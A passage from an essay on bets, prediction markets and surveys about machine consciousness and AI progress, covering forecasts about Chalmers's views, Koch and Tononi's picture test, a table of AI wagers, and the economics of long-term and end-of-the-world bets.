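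The claim that Ray Kurzweil predicted AI consciousness for 2026 seems to come from interviews in which he gave a later date or none. A summary of one video, *Ray Kurzweil weighs in on AI consciousness* (2026), says AI consciousness might emerge in 2029, and TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* says he expects acceptance within years of machines acting conscious. No original statement with the date 2026 has turned up, so counting it among his failed predictions would be unfair.

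### Betting on what a philosopher will believe

Another way to settle such a bet is to defer to a person whose judgement both sides respect. In November 2023 the Metaculus user will_aldred posted two questions of this kind, *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* and *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* Robert Long is a philosopher who works on the welfare of AI systems.

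In November 2025 forecasters gave Chalmers a 57 percent chance and Long a 61 percent chance. In December 2024 they had given Chalmers 57 percent and Long 25 percent. One question had 18 forecasters and the other had 28, so a few newcomers can change either forecast substantially.

In Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, Long estimated that the best AI systems had a 5 percent chance of being moral patients at the time, and that this would rise to 40 percent by 2030. Moral patients are beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Some philosophers think a being could be one without being conscious, so this is not quite a forecast about consciousness.

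Chalmers's own estimate was lower than the forecasters'. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reports in *AI and Consciousness* that Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25 percent confidence in conscious AI within a decade. Chalmers thought it reasonable to give somewhat more than an even chance that engineers would build systems with the features many theorists look for, such as senses, memory and a unified set of goals. He then gave at least an even chance that such systems would be conscious, and multiplying the two chances gives roughly a quarter. Two people could bet on the first step using a list of tasks and features, but the second depends on the philosophical dispute over what makes a system conscious.

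The forecasters expected Chalmers to become more favourable than his 2023 estimate of 25 percent implied, unless he had already done so by the time they answered. If he changes his mind only when he gets new evidence, and has no idea in advance which way it will point, his possible future estimates should average 25 percent. A 57 percent chance that he becomes at least 50 percent sure would make the average at least 28.5 percent. If "believing" means being 80 percent sure, the average would be at least about 46 percent.

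Chalmers could accept a mistaken new theory and conclude that a machine is conscious when it is not. He might also remain unconvinced that a conscious machine is conscious if he had no good evidence. His answer could even change without any change in machines. Horgan recalls that in 1994 Chalmers speculated that a thermostat might be a little conscious because it processes a little information. If Chalmers came to believe this by 2030, he would presumably have to say the same of a pocket calculator.

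Manifold's *When will I believe an AI is conscious with >66% credence?* uses its creator's own opinion as the proxy for machine consciousness. He put the chance that ChatGPT was conscious at 33 percent, but he admits he does not know what evidence would be compelling. One experiment he suggests is to ask a language model how similar its experiences of two words are, then see whether its internal workings predict the answers. Accurate predictions would show that the answers depend on something inside the model, though not necessarily on an experience.

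### Surveys and a declaration by experts

Questions about opinion surveys have been much easier to settle. *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict philosophers' views on the consciousness of future AI systems. They forecast that 52.7 percent would accept or lean towards the view that some future systems will be conscious. In the survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 39.19 percent did, and only about 3 percent said the same of the AI systems of 2020.

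A Metaculus question asked what percentage of US adults in the 2021 AIMS survey said that robots or AIs could ever be sentient. The answer was 34.8 percent. Schwitzgebel also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, which gives figures of 25 percent for conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100. A bet on a survey result is easy to settle, but the majority of respondents can be wrong about whether a machine feels pain.

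The Manifold prediction market *In what year will a conscious computer be built?* resolves when a reputable institution or leading journal publishes a declaration that computers should be considered conscious. At least ten experts must sign the declaration, each with a relevant doctorate and a research post.

Ten signatures is a very low threshold. Thousands of people have the required qualifications, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. If ten qualified people signed a declaration that a machine was conscious, the market would pay out even if a thousand others signed a declaration to the contrary. The opposite error is just as possible, because experts who were nearly sure that a machine was conscious might sign only a cautious statement that it could be, which would not count.

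The percentages are also conditional on a declaration appearing before 2100, because the market resolves as "Not Applicable" if none does. Traders gave 31 percent to the years 2025–2031. If they thought there was a one-in-five chance of a declaration before 2100, their overall probability for those years would be about 6 percent.

Manifold's *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* uses similar conditions but has a deadline, so a bet on "yes" can lose. The market's probability was 47 percent in February 2025, 72 percent in April and 60 percent in September. Only about a dozen people had traded on it, with play money, so these swings are weak evidence of expert opinion.

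### Koch and Tononi's picture test

A bet might instead depend on a test of the machine. Koch and Tononi (2008) proposed one in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared in the same IEEE Spectrum report as Nordmann's essay. They first listed things that consciousness does not seem to require. Dreamers, for example, are conscious with almost no input from the world, and a patient who could form no new long-term memories was plainly conscious. So Koch and Tononi did not want to test a machine for emotion, memory or conversation.

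Their test follows from an argument about cameras. A sensor with a million light detectors, each either on or off, can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, so it can hold a lot of information. But each detector works independently, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change what any of them does. A person, by contrast, sees a picture as a whole. Koch and Tononi concluded that consciousness needs many possible states in a single integrated system.

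The machine therefore has to look at a picture and explain what makes that scene different from countless others. Their example is a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A good answer would be that it shows a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and that one man has his hands up because another is pointing a gun at him. To pass, the machine must do this for any scene, well enough that a human judge cannot tell its answers from a person's.

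In 2008 no program came close to passing, and Koch and Tononi called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. AI systems in 2026 routinely describe photographs this way, including who is threatening whom. Nobody seems to have run the full test with a judge and unlimited scenes, but a machine might well pass it soon, if one cannot already.

Koch would no longer accept an ordinary computer passing a test as evidence that it is conscious. In his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, he argues that a conventional digital computer has almost no integrated information, whatever program it runs. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated black hole, which does not pull the computer into itself. He thinks engineers might build a conscious machine, but only with hardware whose parts affect one another much as neurons do.

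The theory supports this conclusion more directly than it supports the test. Phi depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, while the picture test depends only on the answers. If the same program ran on an ordinary chip and on a brain-like one, it would give identical descriptions of the robbery and both machines would pass, although Koch would consider only the second a candidate for consciousness.

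The test could also miss a machine that the theory counts as conscious. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who criticised Kurzweil's reliance on hardware trends, has pointed out that by the theory's mathematics, a compact disc player running error-correction codes could be far more conscious than a person. The player would still fail the test, because it couldn't describe the picture of the liquor store. Aaronson meant the example as an objection to the theory, and many people find it convincing. But even someone who accepts the theory has to regard the picture test as a bad proxy for consciousness, since it can pass machines that the theory counts as unconscious and fail ones that it counts as conscious.

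### Schwitzgebel's case that we will not know

Schwitzgebel thinks there is a more basic difficulty than finding the right test. He argues that engineers will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

Schwitzgebel's argument starts from ten features that consciousness might require. One is unity, meaning that everything a subject experiences at a given moment belongs to a single larger experience. Another is the ability to know about one's own experiences. If either is essential, an AI system without it cannot be conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot discover which features are essential by examining our own minds or analysing the concept of consciousness, and that scientists will not find out in the near future. If he is right, we have no way to judge whether a machine with only some of the features is conscious.

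The experts' disagreement supports him. In 2017, Dehaene and two colleagues argued that a few changes could make a self-driving car conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block think conscious AI is very far off, if it is possible at all. They all know the evidence about human brains, so more evidence of the same kind may not resolve their disagreement.

Disagreement today is weaker support for his forecast that it will last, because researchers could still find an argument or an experiment that persuades most of them. The 2025 experiment is not encouraging, however, since dozens of researchers tested two theories on the one kind of system that everybody agrees is conscious, with the theorists' cooperation, and did not refute the central ideas of either theory.

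Schwitzgebel's argument covers only the near term, so it does not rule out a direct bet with a distant deadline. Two people could bet today on whether scientists in 2126 will conclude that the AI systems of 2026 were conscious. They would have to leave the winnings to their heirs and preserve the machines in case those scientists need to examine them.

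## What the wagers can and cannot test

People who bet on machine intelligence or consciousness have always had to choose a proxy, and some proxies are much better than others. Two more bets help compare them. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) announced a bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

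In the table, the side named first bets that the event will happen. The break-even probabilities are for that side and ignore interest.

| Parties and year | Claim in dispute | Proxy | Judge | Stakes | Break-even | Deadline | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and others v. Levy, 1968 | Machines will soon outplay a strong chess player | A match against Levy | None needed | £500 at first | 50% | August 1978 | Levy won |
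| Koch v. Chalmers, 1998 | Science will find the neural signature of consciousness | A small set of special neurons | The two men | A case of wine | 50% | 2023 | Chalmers won |
| Kurzweil v. Kapor, 2002 | Machines will match human intelligence | A long Turing test | Committee of three | $10,000 each | 50% | End of 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky v. Caplan, 2017 | AI will destroy humanity | No biological humans left on Earth | A third party, if unclear | $100 now for $200 later | 50% | 1 January 2030 | Open |
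| Barnett v. Caplan, 2023 | AI will reason well about economics | As on five of six exams | Caplan, with an appeal | $500 each | 50% | 30 January 2029 | Open, Barnett likely to win |
| Koch v. Chalmers, 2023 | As in 1998 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Unknown | 2048 | Open |
| Brundage v. Marcus, 2024 | AI will come close to AGI | Eight of ten tasks | Agreed panel | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 | Open |
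| MacAskill and two others v. Moll and Ho, 2026 | AI will make the economy explode | A 15% rise in US output per person | Official statistics | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Open |

### The case for betting

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly launched Long Bets in 2002 to hold forecasters to account. As Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) explained in *Wanna Bet?*, a sceptic can answer a grand claim with "Would you bet on that?", and the site then keeps the terms public until the deadline. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, publishing a prediction costs $50. Anyone can challenge it, and both sides must explain in writing why they expect to be right. Each stakes at least $200, and the winner's charity receives the money.

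Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argue that betting forces people to make their claims precise and makes empty confidence expensive. Hanson built a prototype market in "idea futures", where people bet on how scientists will settle a controversy. Caplan (2015) offered the commentator John Podhoretz a bet about a nuclear Iran, calling betting "a great substitute for fruitless argument". He proposed long odds because Podhoretz had used the words "effectively ensures". Someone who is 95 percent sure of a claim should be willing to risk up to $19 to win $1. Podhoretz asked why the odds were so long, then said he was too bored to continue.

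Negotiation can make a wager much more precise, as the growth bet shows. Moll and MacAskill settled most of the terms on the social network X in two days. They replaced "explosive growth" with a rise of at least 15 percent in real US output per person. The rise is measured against the highest level reached at any time up to a year earlier, so that a mere recovery from a slump would not count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and climbed back to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15 percent, but MacAskill would not win. Only humans count as persons under the terms, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

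### What the stakes reveal

Small stakes are weak evidence of belief. Suppose an author bets $10,000 on Kurzweil's side while privately giving the machine only a 40 percent chance of success. His expected loss is 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 10,000, or $2,000, which is a modest price for decades of publicity, especially since the money goes to charity anyway.

A bettor's reputation may be worth more than the money at stake. One reader at Econlib (2016) thought the real penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation. Another replied that Caplan had protected himself from it with his "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises not to shame his losing opponents. Reputation can also distort which bets people accept. Someone known for winning every bet, as Caplan was, has a reason to accept only those he is very likely to win.

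A refusal, such as Musk's, reveals even less than an acceptance. It seems fair to hold a refusal of generous odds against someone who claims near-certainty, but only if the terms of the bet match what he claimed.

### Twenty-seven years at even stakes

Money in a long bet could have been earning a return elsewhere. The essayist Gwern Branwen worked out the cost in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. He assumed that shares return 7 percent a year and that the cautious fund holding the Long Bets stakes returns 3 percent after fees. A stake *b* left in shares for *t* years grows to *b* × 1.07^t. In Long Bets, the winner's charity gets both stakes, 2*b* × 1.03^t, and the bettor's chance of winning is *p*. Betting therefore raises more for charity only if

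2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet runs for 27 years, long enough for $10,000 in shares to grow to about $62,100. The winner's charity would get about $44,400 from the bet, so a bettor who is 70 percent confident of winning has an expected return of $31,100, half of what the shares would bring. Even a bettor certain of winning would do better with the shares.

The 3 percent return is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), the blogger Jeff Kaufman assumes that the fund also earns 7 percent and that the foundation takes half of the growth, as its rules provide. The winner's charity then gets about $72,100 after 27 years. To a bettor who is 70 percent confident, that is worth $50,500 on average, which is still less than $62,100. The table gives the confidence a bettor needs under each assumption.

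| Length of bet | Fund returns 3% | Fund returns 7%, foundation takes half the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | 77% |
| 27 years | Cannot pay | 86% |

The programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software replied to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that the analysis is correct but hardly anyone makes a long bet to maximise a donation. Warren Buffett, for example, bet on the site that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds because he wanted to make a point to investors. This is a good defence of Long Bets as a public forum. It also means we can't infer much from the stakes about how likely bettors think they are to win, because they are knowingly paying for something other than a chance to win.

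Gwern found that few people wanted to pay. By February 2017, the site had registered 29 bets in about fifteen years. He offered to bet against four of its predictions, including one that people would be able to fax solid objects by 2020, but only one of the predictors had shown any interest. He recommended that the site invest the stakes in shares, screen out silly predictions and allow uneven odds, or else close.

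The rule requiring even stakes is the hardest to defend. Someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance has no reason to bet at even stakes against someone who is certain of it, because the average gain is zero. Neither Brundage and Marcus nor Moll and MacAskill could have made their bets on the site. The Long Now Foundation says that "odds-making is for gamblers" and that a simple win or loss forces clarity, but clarity comes from the resolution criteria, and the growth bet, made at four to one, has very clear ones.

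Gwern's most useful finding was that, by his count, more than three times as many expired predictions had turned out false as true. People who publish bold predictions on such a site are evidently overconfident as a group, which no single bet could have shown.

### One bet gives one answer

Suppose Kurzweil's theory, that engineers will copy the brain's design, gives a 90 percent chance that a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor's theory gives 10 percent. An observer who started with equal confidence in both should favour Kurzweil's theory nine to one after a pass. But a third theory, that machines can learn to converse by predicting text, might also have given a 90 percent chance. If so, a pass would be no reason to prefer Kurzweil's theory to that one.

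Luck also affects who wins a wager. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Their prices fell by almost half, and Baer and colleagues credit Simon's win with transforming the environmental movement. But metal prices can rise in one decade and fall in the next, so if environmentalists did change their minds because of a single decade, they put too much weight on the bet.

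The growth bet has a similar gap, because its title mentions AI but its terms do not require AI to cause the growth. This will probably not matter, since few other causes could raise output by 15 percent in a year.

Sometimes a wager's outcome has little to do with the original question. In 2011 the web developer Jeremy Keith predicted that the web address of his own prediction would stop working within eleven years. It still worked in 2022, so he lost. He and his opponent, Matthew Haughey, agreed that links elsewhere still stop working quickly, according to the Long Now Foundation's *A Long Bet on Link Rot Is Resolved* (2022). Haughey observed that they had really bet on the survival of the Long Bets site, whose owners could keep the address working themselves. AI companies have similar control over a test score, since they can train a model for a particular test.

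Precise criteria can also be badly chosen. Matthew Barnett, who is betting on AI in Caplan's exams, had earlier bet on slower progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes him as saying that he would very probably lose that bet. He thought his timelines had been too long. He also admitted that he had not considered the milestones carefully and had not noticed that past trends already suggested he would lose.

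### Disputes over wording

The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that an event of "bioterror or bioerror" beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. Covid-19 killed enough people, but Rees could win only if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. According to Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, the two men agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named health agencies said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

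Pinker expected to win because the agencies were saying nothing, although he put the chance of a leak at 60 percent. In his letter *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and accepted that winning it would not resolve the scientific question. The new criterion made the bet easy to judge because the outcome depended on what agencies would announce rather than on what had happened in Wuhan.

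Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of winning is about 17 percent. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, more than twice the usual rate.

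Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This keeps the bet closer to what the two men disagree about, but it works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan. Marcus and Musk would probably not accept each other as judge.

### Betting on the end of the world

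Someone who bets that a disaster will kill everyone cannot collect after winning. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, which is to give the money up front to the person who expects the disaster. Caplan used this arrangement in 2017, when he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then.

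Let *p* be the probability that AI ends the world in time. Yudkowsky keeps the $100 in any case and pays back $200 with probability 1 − *p*. His average gain is

100 − 200(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is zero when *p* is one half, and Caplan's average gain is its negative. So, ignoring interest, the bet is fair if the chance of doom is 50 percent. Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks doom is more likely than that, and Caplan if he thinks it is less likely.

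Interest changes the answer considerably over thirteen years. If Caplan could earn 2 percent a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to $129. The bet would then be fair if 200(1 − *p*) = 129, or *p* is about 35 percent. At 5.5 percent a year, his money would double without any bet. Caplan described the wager as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

A deeper problem is that the pessimist could take out an ordinary loan instead. Someone who borrows $100 at 3 percent above inflation owes $147 after thirteen years, and has to repay it only if the world still exists. The bet costs $200 in the same circumstances. The loan is therefore cheaper whatever the probability of doom, so a pessimist who could get one but takes the bet must have some other reason.

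Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection to a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. Colbourn will repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That amounts to about 21 percent interest a year. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent. His main motive was to show publicly that he took the danger seriously, and he thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money immediately.

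Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, so for him the bet mostly tested whether Colbourn would be honest and solvent enough to pay. He calculated that he needed to receive 60 percent of the promised sum to do better than investing in shares.

Colbourn has since accepted a bet with Caplan too, taking $250 in return for paying Caplan $500 on 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan writes that nobody else had tried to make such a bet with him since 2017. He adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who claimed to do this. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a person who gives it a 30 percent chance would have a 70 percent chance of having to live with the debts.

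Money may also be worth little to the winner if AI makes everyone rich. MacAskill's side of the growth bet wins $4 for every $1 it risks, so it breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 20 percent. If such growth made a dollar worth half as much to the winners, the $4 would be worth $2 to them, and the break-even probability would rise to one third. MacAskill has asked for any winnings to go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which may make them more useful, unless the growth arrives too late for the charity to help.

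Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. In response, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against such early dates. He conceded that the offer would not work for people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, which makes the people with the most extreme forecasts the hardest to bet against.

### Forecasting platforms and scorecards

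Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems by asking for a probability instead of money. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who says 85 percent gets a penalty of 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 percent does best by saying so, because the average penalty is then 0.21, compared with 0.23 for saying 85 percent. Forecasters don't have to find an opponent or set aside savings, and they can change their answers when new evidence appears. Kapor and Kurzweil's stakes have been even since 2002, while the Metaculus forecast on Barnett's question about their bet had reached 85 percent by October 2025.

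Scores become informative when they cover many questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* examines a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in which 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, did about equally well, and both groups underestimated AI progress. This shared error is much better evidence of a general bias than one lost bet. However, results on 38 short-term questions don't show how well the same people can forecast an event thirty years away.

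Published scorecards such as Brooks's also cover many predictions, and he can publish them without anyone's agreement. But he grades his own predictions, whereas in a bet the opponent has a reason to object to a lenient grade. This is probably the main advantage of betting over the other methods.

### What a bet can answer

A bet can address Rennie's criticism that the forecasts are too vague to test. A forecaster who agrees to a deadline, a judge and written criteria has said what would prove him wrong, even if the stakes are tiny. Kurzweil did this for the Turing test in 2002, but not for most of the predictions in his books or for the singularity itself.

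The charge of wishful thinking is harder to answer with a wager. Staking money makes a hopeful exaggeration more expensive, but people who badly want something to happen often bet on it. A forecaster who fears disappointment might more sensibly bet against the singularity, so that he at least gets some money if it never comes.

Betting does not answer the charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith. Bringsjord and his co-authors object to people's grounds for believing, and a person can bet on a belief without evidence for it. Winning the bet in 2029 would not mean he had evidence when he made it in 2002.

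Winning a bet also does not show that the winner's argument was sound, because an argument with a false premise or a faulty step can still reach a true conclusion. Someone who expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 because 2029 is a prime number would win as much as someone with a good theory of language. To tell them apart, we would have to read their reasons, which Long Bets makes both sides write down.
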